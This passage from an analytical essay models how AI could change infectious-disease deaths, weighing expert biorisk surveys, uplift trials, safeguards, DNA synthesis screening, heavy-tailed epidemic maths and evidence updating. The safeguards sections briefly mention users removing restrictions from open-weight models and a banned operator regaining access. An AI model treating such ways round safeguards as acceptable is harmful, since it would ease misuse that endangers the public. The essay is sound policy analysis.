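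It is tempting to conclude that the risk is now 1.5% a year. If a forecaster had given AI a 10% chance of passing the test by early 2026, their 0.3% would be a weighted average:

0.3% = 10% × 1.5% + 90% × 0.17%

If they learned that AI had passed, they would replace the average with 1.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but there are several reasons not to apply it mechanically.

Forecasters may treat a condition partly as evidence about the rest of the world. Participants who thought such a score was at least five years away may have pictured AI that was also much better at guiding practical work. o3 arrived without all of those abilities. That summer, novices using models of the same generation did no better than the other participants on the main outcome of the Active Site trial. The experts may have been right that highly capable laboratory assistants would make the world more dangerous, but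 wrong to treat the VCT score as a sign that such assistants had arrived.

Participants also answered a long series of questions about how AI might increase the risk. Such a series can encourage people to raise their estimate with each question, even when they are unsure how much a particular test matters.

A later survey gives some direct evidence. The institute began it after August 2025, several months after AI had passed the test, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The participants were different, and some may not have known about the VCT result, so the comparison is imperfect. But if most experts had believed that this one result raised the risk fivefold, the later median would probably have been higher.

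The 1.5% figure still deserves some weight. Dismissing a warning sign only after it has appeared would be too convenient, and the best models now score well above o3. A reasonable forecaster would move some way from 0.3% towards 1.5%, and further if better evidence of practical uplift appeared.

### The survey on the Active Site trial

In the later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the trial's participants would complete all three core tasks. These forecasts could be compared with the trial's actual result.

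| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do and how much LLMs would help them. Superforecasters were the most accurate. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, though their ranking stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the resampled data.

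Across the two surveys, the forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on an exam, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. A forecaster therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that AI always advances faster, or always matters less, than experts say.

The participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Both surveys included accidents, but this one defined the event slightly more broadly than the first, because an outbreak with fewer than 100,000 deaths would still count if it caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The broader definition should raise the probability a little, so the two surveys' medians are not exactly comparable.

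Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it the same and 9 raising it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best began with a median of 0.18% and ended at 0.10%. Their answers support a somewhat lower estimate, but skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting terrorism or accidents.

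Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a future trial in which 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the LLM group succeeded, the median was 1.3%. The forecasters did not expect such results soon, and their median prediction for the LLM group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A later reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND found that bad advice from the models had caused some of the failures, which is a reason to expect higher success rates than these.

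### How far apart forecasters are

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably in the second round. By then, participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

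The average is higher than the median. Since a quarter of the forecasts were 1% or more and another quarter were between 0.3% and 1%, the average must have been at least 0.33%, and a few very high answers would have pushed it well above that. A health ministry that thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the average to calculate expected deaths. But the highest answers may be careless or come from people who misunderstood the question, which is a good reason to report both the average and the median.

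Forecasts of different events can be hard to reconcile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces median forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population by the end of 2030, and experts gave 1.22%, or roughly 0.15% a year over about eight years. That yearly figure is half of the 0.3% that the later experts gave for any human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people, even though 1% of the world's population is about 80 million. If the sizes of human-caused epidemics followed the same heavy-tailed pattern as natural ones, with an α of 0.71, only about 1% of those that killed 100,000 would go on to kill 80 million.

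The two groups of experts could both be right only if engineered pathogens were far more likely than natural ones to cause enormous epidemics. More probably, people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart and give similar numbers for very different events. A forecaster should therefore check a survey's threshold, period and definition before using its estimate, and not expect its answers to be precise to within a factor of two or three.

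### Safeguards as conditions

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if models also had safeguards and synthesis screening was compulsory. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase above the original 0.3%.

This is an expert judgement about a package of measures, and nobody has tested it in practice. The scenario assumed that companies would keep the weights of the most capable models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions. It also assumed that major economies would require DNA and RNA suppliers to check customers and orders. A forecaster shouldn't use 0.4% unless those conditions hold, but can weight the two figures. If AI had given non-experts that much ability and there were a 30% chance that the whole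 package was in place, the risk would be about 1% a year:

30% × 0.4% + 70% × 1.25% = 0.995%

Safeguards on a company's own models include training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out such requests, and having staff investigate suspicious accounts. These measures make misuse harder and can stop some attempts early, but they also block some legitimate research and apply only to people who use that company's service.

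Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem for the scenario. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and try to remove its restrictions, and the developer can't recall the copies. The best of these models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so a safeguard on today's leading model may delay wide access to its abilities without preventing it. Delay can still save lives if it gives governments time to improve screening and vaccines. Removing dangerous material from the training data could give more lasting protection, because the model would then contain less dangerous information.

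Synthesis screening applies whichever model a customer has used, so it becomes more important as capable models spread. Rules at the end of 2025 fell well short of the study's condition. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, was voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but suppliers would not have to comply until the European Parliament and member states agreed on a law.

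California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the EU requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. Neither requires developers to keep model weights private. For now, a forecaster should treat model safeguards as partly in place and universal screening as a condition not yet met.

### What the misuse disclosures add

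Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases of possible biological misuse mentioned earlier, which the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts but does not claim that they meant any harm. Two of the cases concerned toxins, which can't cause an epidemic because they don't spread from person to person.

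The safeguards had mixed results. In one case, filters restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given limited help. In the toxin cases, the filters did little to hinder the work, because they were meant to stop novices from making known weapons and much of this research could also lead to medicines. One operator regained access within days of a ban. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that companies should offer the most powerful capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

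Forecasters can't estimate a yearly rate of attempted attacks from these cases, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples, other companies may see different activity, and nobody knows how many cases went undetected. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also said it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind, so there are no earlier data for judging whether such activity is rising.

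The cases should still affect how a forecaster divides the risk between accidents and attacks. They involve trained people backed by institutions, whereas most uplift trials and Righetti's model focus on individuals acting alone. AI help with legitimate but risky research could raise the chance of an accident even if nobody planned an attack. None of the surveys reports how much of its 0.3% comes from accidents, so anyone using that figure has little guidance for making this division.

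### Arguments for lower and higher estimates

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that assessing the risk requires both a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a robust way of testing that account. They found that the studies available then did not support popular fears about LLMs and biological tools. Models have improved greatly since, so that finding is out of date, but a model's exam score alone still does not meet their standard for estimating the risk of an epidemic.

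The best argument for a low estimate is that very few people want to kill strangers indiscriminately. Most terrorists have political aims that an uncontrollable epidemic would damage, and it could kill their own supporters. Guns and bombs are also easier to obtain and work more reliably. COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus can do, yet it did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. If almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic, making it easier to cause one raises the yearly probability only slightly.

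People who worry more about this risk reply that intent partly depends on ability. Someone who expects to fail may never try, so the small number of past attempts could reflect the difficulty of the work as much as a lack of interest. A few groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted mass death for its own sake. People acting alone may also care less about harming supporters, because they have few. Organisations sometimes try methods they once thought too ambitious. Al-Qaeda's leaders, for example, at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

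Both sides can explain the lack of past attacks, so the record is only weak evidence for either view. More evidence on intent would help, but intelligence agencies hold most of it. Lack of intent is also a weaker reason to expect few accidents.

The number of people who would try to cause an epidemic if success seemed likely may matter as much for this forecast as the size of the uplift from AI, which gets most of the attention in polarized debates about AI. Righetti's estimates suggest that a figure for that number could be off by a factor of ten.

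### A working estimate

The latest survey median, 0.2% a year, is a reasonable starting point for a world in which AI stays as it was at the end of 2026. It is slightly too high for this scenario because forecasters included the AI progress they expected by 2028. But the average forecast is higher than the median, and the historical record is consistent with a rate several times the median, so there is little reason to use a lower figure.

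Further AI progress could leave that risk almost unchanged or raise it greatly. The next table covers three cases and uses the surveys' conditional forecasts for the two worse ones. The probabilities of the cases are judgements.

| Case for 2027–2036 | Chance of this case | Yearly risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds little practical help, or safeguards offset it | 60% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
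| AI gives novices about a fivefold uplift in laboratory trials | 30% | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| AI has the broader effect that experts imagined in the 2025 study | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Weighted average | | | 0.48% |

On these assumptions, further AI progress raises the average yearly risk from 0.2% to about 0.5%. The chance of at least one human-caused epidemic in the decade rises from 2% to almost 5%. In the most likely case AI adds nothing, so the whole increase comes from the two less likely cases. With further AI progress, the yearly risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 2%, and someone who finds the sceptics more persuasive could defend a number near the bottom of that range.

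The added risk is 0.28 percentage points a year, which means about 7,000 expected deaths a year at Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. His average is probably too low here, because it includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. If the average human-caused epidemic killed as many people as COVID-19 (22.1 million), the same added risk would mean about 62,000 expected deaths a year.

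## Combining the two effects in one forecast

To combine AI's benefits and harms, a forecaster can express each of them as an expected number of deaths a year:

change in expected deaths = added yearly probability × mean deaths per epidemic − deaths averted in existing disease − deaths averted by faster response

The result is positive if AI raises expected deaths and negative if it lowers them. The added yearly probability is the chance of a human-caused epidemic with further AI progress, minus the chance without it. The mean deaths per epidemic is the average toll of such an epidemic, including the rare enormous ones. Deaths averted in existing disease are those that AI-assisted drugs and vaccines prevent beyond what ordinary research would have. Deaths averted by faster response are those that AI prevents during epidemics, including natural ones, by bringing tests, treatments and vaccines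 sooner.

The probability and the mean have to refer to the same kind of event. If the probability is for epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, the mean must leave out smaller ones.

### The break-even severity

Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, the medians from the 2025 expert survey. Suppose it also averts 120,000 deaths a year from existing disease, like the invented vaccine that AI brought forward by two years. Leaving faster response aside for now, the change in expected deaths is:

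0.012 × mean deaths per epidemic − 120,000

The net change in expected deaths is zero when human-caused epidemics kill 10 million people on average. AI lowers expected deaths if the average is below that and raises them if it is above. Both inputs are on the high side, since the vaccine might fail and the working estimate of the added risk was only 0.28 percentage points, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

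The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed far fewer than 10 million people, while COVID-19 killed more than 20 million.

The break-even point also depends on which benefits count. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the dangers of engineered pandemics with the benefits of science as a whole, including higher incomes as well as better health. It finds that faster science would still be worthwhile unless the new dangers raised yearly deaths by about 0.15% of the population, which today is roughly 12 million people, or a hundred times the 120,000 in this example. A person could therefore think that AI will increase deaths from infectious disease and still favour developing it for its other benefits.

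### How the tail decides the answer

A Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, makes it easy to explore how much the mean depends on the largest epidemics. Suppose human-caused epidemics range from L = 100,000 deaths to H = 8 billion, roughly the world's population. With a tail exponent α (other than 1), the mean is:

mean = L × α ÷ (1 − α) × [(H/L)^(1−α) − 1] ÷ [1 − (L/H)^α]

The next table uses four values of α, from the lightest tail to the heaviest, with the same 1.2 points of added probability and 120,000 deaths averted.

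| Tail exponent α | Mean deaths per epidemic | Added deaths a year | Change after subtracting 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.54 million | 6,400 | −114,000 |
| 0.71 | 6.2 million | 75,000 | −45,000 |
| 0.62 | 12 million | 144,000 | +24,000 |
| 0.5 | 28 million | 340,000 | +220,000 |

The sign changes at an exponent of about 0.64. The two middle rows use published estimates from historical epidemics, and their results have opposite signs. Cirillo and Taleb estimated 0.62. Marani and colleagues estimated 0.71, but they fitted it to the intensity of epidemics, so applying it to total deaths is only approximate.

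Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is very uncertain. They estimated 1/α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Moving one standard error in either direction gives exponents from 0.91 to 0.47, and means from 1.8 million to 36 million in this Pareto distribution. A log-normal curve, which has a thinner tail, also fits the historical epidemics about as well as a power law does.

More data on ordinary epidemics would hardly help. Lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 0.5 raises the median death toll in the table's range only from about 180,000 to about 400,000, but it makes the mean more than fifty times as large. No epidemic in history has killed more than a billion people, yet with the lower exponent, epidemics of that size make up 0.65% of the total and account for 65% of expected deaths.

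The upper limit matters for the same reason. If the exponent is 0.5 but no epidemic can kill more than 800 million people, the mean falls from 28 million to 8.9 million, which is below the break-even point. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, found that their estimate for natural epidemics was similarly sensitive to the limit. When they assumed that no epidemic could be more intense than the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, equivalent to about 140 million deaths a year today, they valued the expected loss of life at $519 billion a year. Without that limit, the figure rose to $1,283 billion.

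Human-caused epidemics may also differ in size from natural ones. Righetti compared several estimates and found that most put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. These averages cover every epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. If α is 0.71, only about a fifth of those epidemics would reach 100,000 deaths, and the first range would rise to roughly 5 million to 23 million for that fifth. Because the adjusted range extends above 10 million and the original averages do not, a forecaster who missed the difference in thresholds could get the sign wrong.

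The forecasters Righetti surveyed thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the natural record implies. Others expect engineered pathogens to be worse than natural ones, because evolution does not select pathogens for killing as many people as possible. We have no good evidence to settle this, so it makes sense to start with the sizes of natural epidemics and test values well above and below them.

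### Why subtracting medians is only an approximation

The 1.2 points of added probability are also less precise than they look. Williams and colleagues reported the median expert's answer with and without the AI capability, and the median may come from a different expert in each case. An example with three invented experts shows how much this can matter.

| | Without the capability | With it | Increase |
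|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 3.0% | 2.7 points |
| Expert C | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Mean | 0.47% | 1.57% | 1.1 points |

Subtracting the medians gives 1.2 points, but the median expert's increase is only 0.5. Means don't have this problem, because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences. Expected deaths depend on the mean, so anyone who has the individual answers should average the experts' increases.

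A forecaster who has only the published medians can subtract one from the other but should allow a wide margin for error. Using medians from different surveys adds to the error, as in the working estimate of 0.28 points, which combines medians from Parry and colleagues and from Williams and colleagues.

### Adding a faster response

If AI reduces the deaths in each epidemic by 10%, it saves about 44,000 lives a year out of the baseline's 442,000 expected deaths from epidemics. It also makes human-caused epidemics less deadly, including those that would have happened without AI. The formula then becomes:

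change = [yearly chance with AI × (1 − cut) − yearly chance without AI] × mean deaths − deaths averted in existing disease − cut × expected deaths from natural epidemics

The "cut" is the share of deaths that the faster response prevents, and the mean is the death toll without it. With a 10% cut, the part in square brackets falls from 1.2% to 1.05%, and the break-even mean rises from 10 million to about 15.6 million. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponent, the forecast changes from 24,000 more deaths a year to about 38,000 fewer.

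A heavier tail also makes a faster response more valuable, because large natural epidemics become more likely too. A forecaster who assumes a heavy tail for human-caused epidemics but keeps a low estimate for natural ones will tend to exaggerate the net harm.

In simulations by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, respiratory epidemics with more than 80,000 deaths kill about 36 million people on average. If human-caused epidemics were that large, the original example would give more than 300,000 extra deaths a year. But cutting epidemic deaths by 10% would save 250,000 of the 2.5 million lives that natural epidemics take in an average simulated year, and it would also make the human-caused epidemics smaller. Together, these reductions would leave about 10,000 extra deaths a year, which is close to zero given how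 uncertain the inputs are.

The next table replaces the round numbers with the earlier working estimates. AI raises the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.48% and cuts deaths in an epidemic by 8%. In 2036 it also averts an expected 69,000 deaths from existing disease, made up of 19,000 from the phase 3 vaccine and 50,000 from the 5% chance that Amodei's scenario comes true.

| Change in expected deaths in 2036 | Using COVID-19's death toll and the 442,000 baseline | Using the simulations by Madhav and colleagues |
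|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemics, after the faster response | +53,000 | +88,000 |
| Natural epidemics | −35,000 | −200,000 |
| Existing disease | −69,000 | −69,000 |
| Total | −51,000 | −181,000 |

On these estimates, AI modestly lowers expected deaths. The result would reverse if human-caused epidemics killed an average of about 43 million people in the first column, or 111 million in the second.

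The result in the first column depends heavily on its assumptions, however. Without the small chance of Amodei's scenario, the benefits and harms almost exactly cancel, although AI would surely help more than one vaccine. If the yearly risk with AI were 2%, the top of the plausible range given earlier, AI would add about 260,000 deaths a year in the first column and 330,000 in the second. A forecaster can fairly conclude only that AI probably lowers mean deaths slightly, with a substantial chance that it raises deaths greatly.

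### Benefits and risks that grow together

More capable AI would probably increase both the benefits and the risks, so a forecaster who samples the two independently will include many unlikely futures.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. Slow progress averts 20,000 deaths a year and adds no risk, while fast progress averts 220,000 and adds 2.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. The averages are the same as before, 120,000 deaths averted and 1.2 points. At 10 million deaths per epidemic, slow progress gives 20,000 fewer expected deaths a year and fast progress gives 20,000 more, so the average net effect is zero.

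A simulation that drew the two effects independently would also average zero. But in a quarter of its runs AI would avert 220,000 deaths without adding any risk, and in another quarter it would add 220,000 deaths because it brought extra risk and few medical benefits. The range of expected outcomes would be eleven times as wide as it should be.

A link between two quantities also changes the average when they are multiplied together. Suppose epidemics would kill 5 million people on average if progress were slow and 15 million if it were fast, because better tools also made pathogens more dangerous. The overall average is still 10 million, and multiplying it by the average added risk of 1.2 percentage points gives 120,000 added deaths a year. But all the added risk comes with fast progress, so the correct figure is half of 2.4% × 15 million, or 180,000. This seems to be a real concern, since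 Righetti's median estimate rises from 14,000 deaths a year to 50,000 if AI can also help people discover dangerous viruses.

Faster response works in the opposite direction. If it cuts deaths by 20% with fast progress and not at all with slow progress, the best defences exist when the risk is highest. With 10 million deaths per epidemic and an initial risk of 0.3%, the response saves an average of 27,000 lives a year in human-caused epidemics. Multiplying the average risk by the average reduction in deaths per epidemic would give only 15,000.

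The risk estimate contains similar links. Righetti's expert reviewers pointed out that someone who succeeds at the difficult laboratory stage of an attack is probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely to succeed at the later stages. He therefore raised his estimate for those stages. Multiplying success rates for average people would have understated the risk.

The simplest approach is to choose a few levels of AI progress, estimate every term separately for each, and then weight the results by how likely each level is. Policy can weaken the link between benefits and risks, for example by giving medical researchers access to a model while restricting it for others, so the forecast should treat safeguards as a separate branch.

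### Two, ten and twenty-five years

The number of years a forecast covers can also determine whether it shows a net rise or a net fall in deaths, because the added risk could begin at once, while the benefits of new medicines take years to arrive.

In the next table, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points from the start, and an epidemic kills 6.2 million people on average. AI-assisted medicines avert no deaths for the first two years, then avert 15,000 more each year until the total reaches 120,000 a year in the tenth year and stays there. The table leaves out faster response to epidemics.

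| Period | Deaths averted by medicines | Expected deaths from added epidemics | Change in mean | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 150,000 | +150,000 | 0 |
| 10 years | 540,000 | 750,000 | +210,000 | −540,000 |
| 25 years | 2.34 million | 1.87 million | −470,000 | −2.34 million |

Over ten years, the median falls by 540,000 deaths while the mean rises by 210,000, because there is an 89% chance that AI causes no additional epidemic in that time. Even over 25 years, the chance of an additional epidemic is about 26%, so the median still reflects only the benefits. At this rate, the chance would take 57 years to pass 50%.

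Natural epidemics have the same pattern. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, four out of five years have no new respiratory epidemic that kills more than about 530 people. The 1.4% of simulated epidemics that kill more than 50 million people cause 68% of all deaths.

A 25-year forecast should allow the yearly benefit and risk to change, whereas the table holds them constant. Other researchers might eventually develop equivalents of the AI-assisted medicines, in which case AI would no longer deserve credit for all 120,000 deaths averted each year. The yearly risk could change as well. In longer-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament, reproduced by Clancy, the experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population was 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The forecasts imply that the yearly risk rises from about 0.15% before 2030 to 0.36% from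 2030 to 2050, then falls to 0.05% from 2050 to 2100.

Superforecasters gave 1.5% and 4%, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.06% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05% after that. Both groups made their forecasts before the recent progress in AI, and people often fail to adjust small probabilities enough for longer periods. The forecasts are still a reason to try a version in which the risk rises for a decade or two and then declines. In that version, a ten-year forecast would look worse than a 25-year one even if medicines arrived quickly.

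### Which number to report

The right number to give for a forecasting question depends on the scoring rule. A yes-or-no question needs the probability of passing the threshold, which neither the mean nor the median provides. For a single-number forecast, the median is best if the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, and the mean is best if it is proportional to the square of the error. When the rules allow it, a full set of percentiles is better than either.

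A health ministry needs the mean to budget for epidemics, but the median is more useful for planning routine services, such as next year's tuberculosis treatment. Over the ten years in the table, deaths would probably fall, so a ministry that looked only at the median might cut spending on infectious disease and then have too little in reserve if an epidemic occurred.

The most useful number for a safety decision is how much the decision itself would change expected deaths. Suppose a safeguard halves the 1.2 points of added risk but delays medical research enough to reduce the 120,000 deaths averted each year by 10%. Each year, it would prevent an expected 0.6% × the mean deaths per epidemic, but the delay would lead to 12,000 more deaths. The safeguard therefore saves lives overall if the mean is above 2 million, whereas AI as a whole raises expected deaths only if the mean is above 10 million.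 Someone whose estimate is between these two figures can believe that AI saves lives on balance and still have good reason to support the safeguard.

The mean is not enough for this kind of decision either, because it depends on guesses about epidemics larger than any on record. Cirillo and Taleb argue that risk managers should concentrate on extremes instead of averages or single estimates. A forecaster can do this by also reporting the chance of more than 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths, with and without the proposed measure.

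Counting deaths also leaves out much of what would be lost if civilisation collapsed or humanity became extinct. Clancy found that whether faster science is desirable could depend on this possibility. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare, then in one version of his model it is better not to speed up science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. For a decision-maker who disagrees with him, an estimate of deaths up to 2036 would leave out this concern.

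### Does attack improve faster than defence?

If AI helped attackers more quickly than it helped defenders, today's balance of benefits and risks would be a poor guide to the future. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that this is already happening. They write for BlueDot Impact, which runs biosecurity courses and funds people building defences. In their view, AI assistance can improve as fast as computing does, while defences depend on physical infrastructure that cannot improve that quickly.

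A faster response can't save more people than would otherwise have died, whereas the harm from attacks has no such limit. The top of the plausible range given earlier was a 30% cut in deaths. Ignoring the benefits of medicines, and starting from a yearly risk of 0.2%, a cut that large would offset a rise in the risk to about 1.1% using COVID-19's death toll and the 442,000 baseline, or 3.2% using Madhav and colleagues' simulations. If the risk rose further, even a 30% cut would not make up for the added danger. The experts' 1.5% lies between those two limits.

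But attackers depend on physical work too. If laboratory work continues to hold novices back, as it did in the Active Site trial, the risk will not rise as quickly as exam scores when AI advice improves. Automated laboratories could remove some of that difficulty, though they would also speed up vaccine research.

Defenders can also build vaccine production capacity, one of the slow parts of a response, before a pandemic starts. Glennerster and colleagues note that it took about two years from the detection of COVID-19 to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and that most of this time was spent expanding production after approval. They estimate that $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year would pay for enough capacity to do it in six months. Companies have little reason to invest that much because COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while in early 2021 the capacity to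 make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Governments could fund this capacity without any further progress in AI.

Scharfman and Strahle agree that the problem is solvable, and they propose defences that would delay, detect, withstand and combat an attack. Delaying attackers lowers the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the other measures mainly reduce the number of deaths. Those other measures are easier to justify when the risk of attack is uncertain, because many of them would also save lives in natural epidemics.

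*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from history that better technology need not make epidemics worse. Between 1500 and 2023, technology became cheaper and more powerful, yet yearly epidemic deaths as a share of the world's population tended to fall. This is a fair objection to the claim that technology always favours attackers. However, the trend is in the logarithm of yearly deaths, which gives a quiet year as much weight as 1918, so it describes typical years much better than the rare disasters that determine the mean. Most of the deaths were also from natural disease, so the trend mainly reflects better living conditions and medicine. It is weak evidence about what would happen if many more people could make a dangerous virus.

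Clancy also discusses the reply that faster progress could shorten the dangerous period by bringing strong defences sooner. The experts' lower implied risk after 2050 fits that idea, though it doesn't show that faster progress would help. If attackers gained new abilities five years early and defenders gained theirs only two years early, the dangerous period would last three years longer.

The argument that attack improves faster than defence is most convincing for the next few years, because a company can release a model in a day but nobody can build vaccine factories or improve the air in millions of buildings that quickly. It is weaker over 25 years, when governments have time to build those defences if they choose to pay for them. In a ten-year forecast, it makes sense to let the added risk grow faster than the benefits of a quicker response for the first five years, and to let the response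 catch up in the last five only if governments have already begun to pay for it.

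## Checking and revising the forecast as evidence arrives

Forecasters of AI's effect on infectious-disease deaths have to rely mostly on evidence that comes sooner than death counts, such as trial results, because waiting to count deaths would take decades and might still leave much uncertain. They should decide in advance how much each finding would change the forecast.

### Why total deaths are a slow and weak test

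About 61 million people die each year. If AI averted 120,000 of those deaths, as in the earlier examples, the total would fall by about 0.2%. The difference between a mild and a severe flu season can be larger than that.

Looking at one disease is of limited help, because estimates of its deaths can be uncertain too. WHO's *Global tuberculosis report 2024*, as quoted by the website Human Progress, put tuberculosis deaths in 2023 at 1.25 million, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 1.13 to 1.37 million. If AI had averted 120,000 tuberculosis deaths that year, the central estimate would have fallen only to 1.13 million, the lower end of that interval.

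Tuberculosis deaths also change by this much for other reasons. In the same report, they rose from 1.34 million in 2019 to 1.42 million in 2021, while the pandemic disrupted care, and then fell by 170,000 over the next two years. Any medicine launched in 2021 would have seemed very effective, whether or not it was.

Revisions to death estimates can also mislead forecasters. WHO first estimated 1.23 million tuberculosis deaths for 2024, but its next report lowered that figure to 1.18 million and gave 1.13 million for 2025, according to Shetty. Comparing the original 2024 figure with the 2025 one would therefore show a fall of 100,000 deaths, twice what WHO now estimates. The figures also take a year or more to appear, so forecasters would wait a long time for evidence that is weak anyway.

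### Crediting a fall in deaths to AI

Tuberculosis deaths fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2025, while AI improved greatly, but that is no evidence that AI caused the fall. To credit AI with preventing deaths, a forecaster needs a product with a known launch date, a trial that measured how well it works, figures for how many people received it, and an estimate of when it would have launched without AI.

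Suppose tuberculosis kills 700,000 people in 2036, when it would have killed 900,000 without a new vaccine. A vaccine launched in 2032 prevents half of deaths among recipients, and coverage has risen by 8 percentage points a year to 40%. The vaccine therefore averts 900,000 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 180,000 deaths in 2036. If it would have launched in 2034 without AI, coverage in 2036 would have been 24%, and it would have averted 108,000 deaths that year.

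| Reason for the lower death toll | Deaths averted in 2036 |
|---|---|
| AI brought the launch forward by two years | 72,000 |
| The vaccine would have existed anyway | 108,000 |
| Other causes, or errors in the estimates | 20,000 |
| Total | 200,000 |

The date the vaccine would have launched without AI matters most and is the hardest to establish. AI's share of the deaths prevented falls to 18,000 if it brought the launch forward by only six months, and rises to the full 180,000 if nobody would have found the vaccine without it. The best time to estimate that date is before the vaccine succeeds, because afterwards its developers have a reason to credit their AI and critics have a reason to deny its role.

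The trial result also may not show how many deaths the vaccine will prevent. Vaccine trials usually count cases of disease, because deaths are too rare, and protection may be weaker in ordinary clinics than in a trial. A staged launch can help, since evaluators can compare districts that receive the vaccine first with similar districts that wait. The pilots of the malaria vaccine RTS,S did this and found a 13% fall in deaths among eligible children, excluding deaths from injuries. Such a comparison can detect an effect of that size even if it is too small to see in the world total.

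Deaths can also rise while a new product is working well. WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025) warns that lasting aid cuts could cause up to 2 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2025 and 2035. Two million would average more than 180,000 a year, enough to hide all the benefit of the vaccine in this example.

### Years without an epidemic

The harms are even harder to check, because both a high and a low estimate of the risk imply that nothing will happen in most years. Take the medians of 0.3% and 1.5% a year from the survey by Williams and colleagues. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is:

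- 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, if the yearly risk is 0.3%
- 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, if the yearly risk is 1.5%

Dividing the second number by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one estimate over the other. A ratio of 1 would mean it favoured neither. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance after ten quiet years.

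It would take about 190 quiet years to favour the lower figure by ten to one, since (0.985 ÷ 0.997)¹⁹⁰ is about 0.1. AI and medicine will change so much in that time that the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones, so in practice nobody can complete this test.

Lowering the death threshold would let evidence accumulate faster. If human-caused epidemics follow the heavy-tailed pattern of natural ones, which is untested, those with at least 10,000 deaths are about five times as common as those with at least 100,000. Gathering the same ten-to-one evidence would then take about 37 years, which is still too slow to guide decisions about AI.

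### One epidemic, and doubts about its origin

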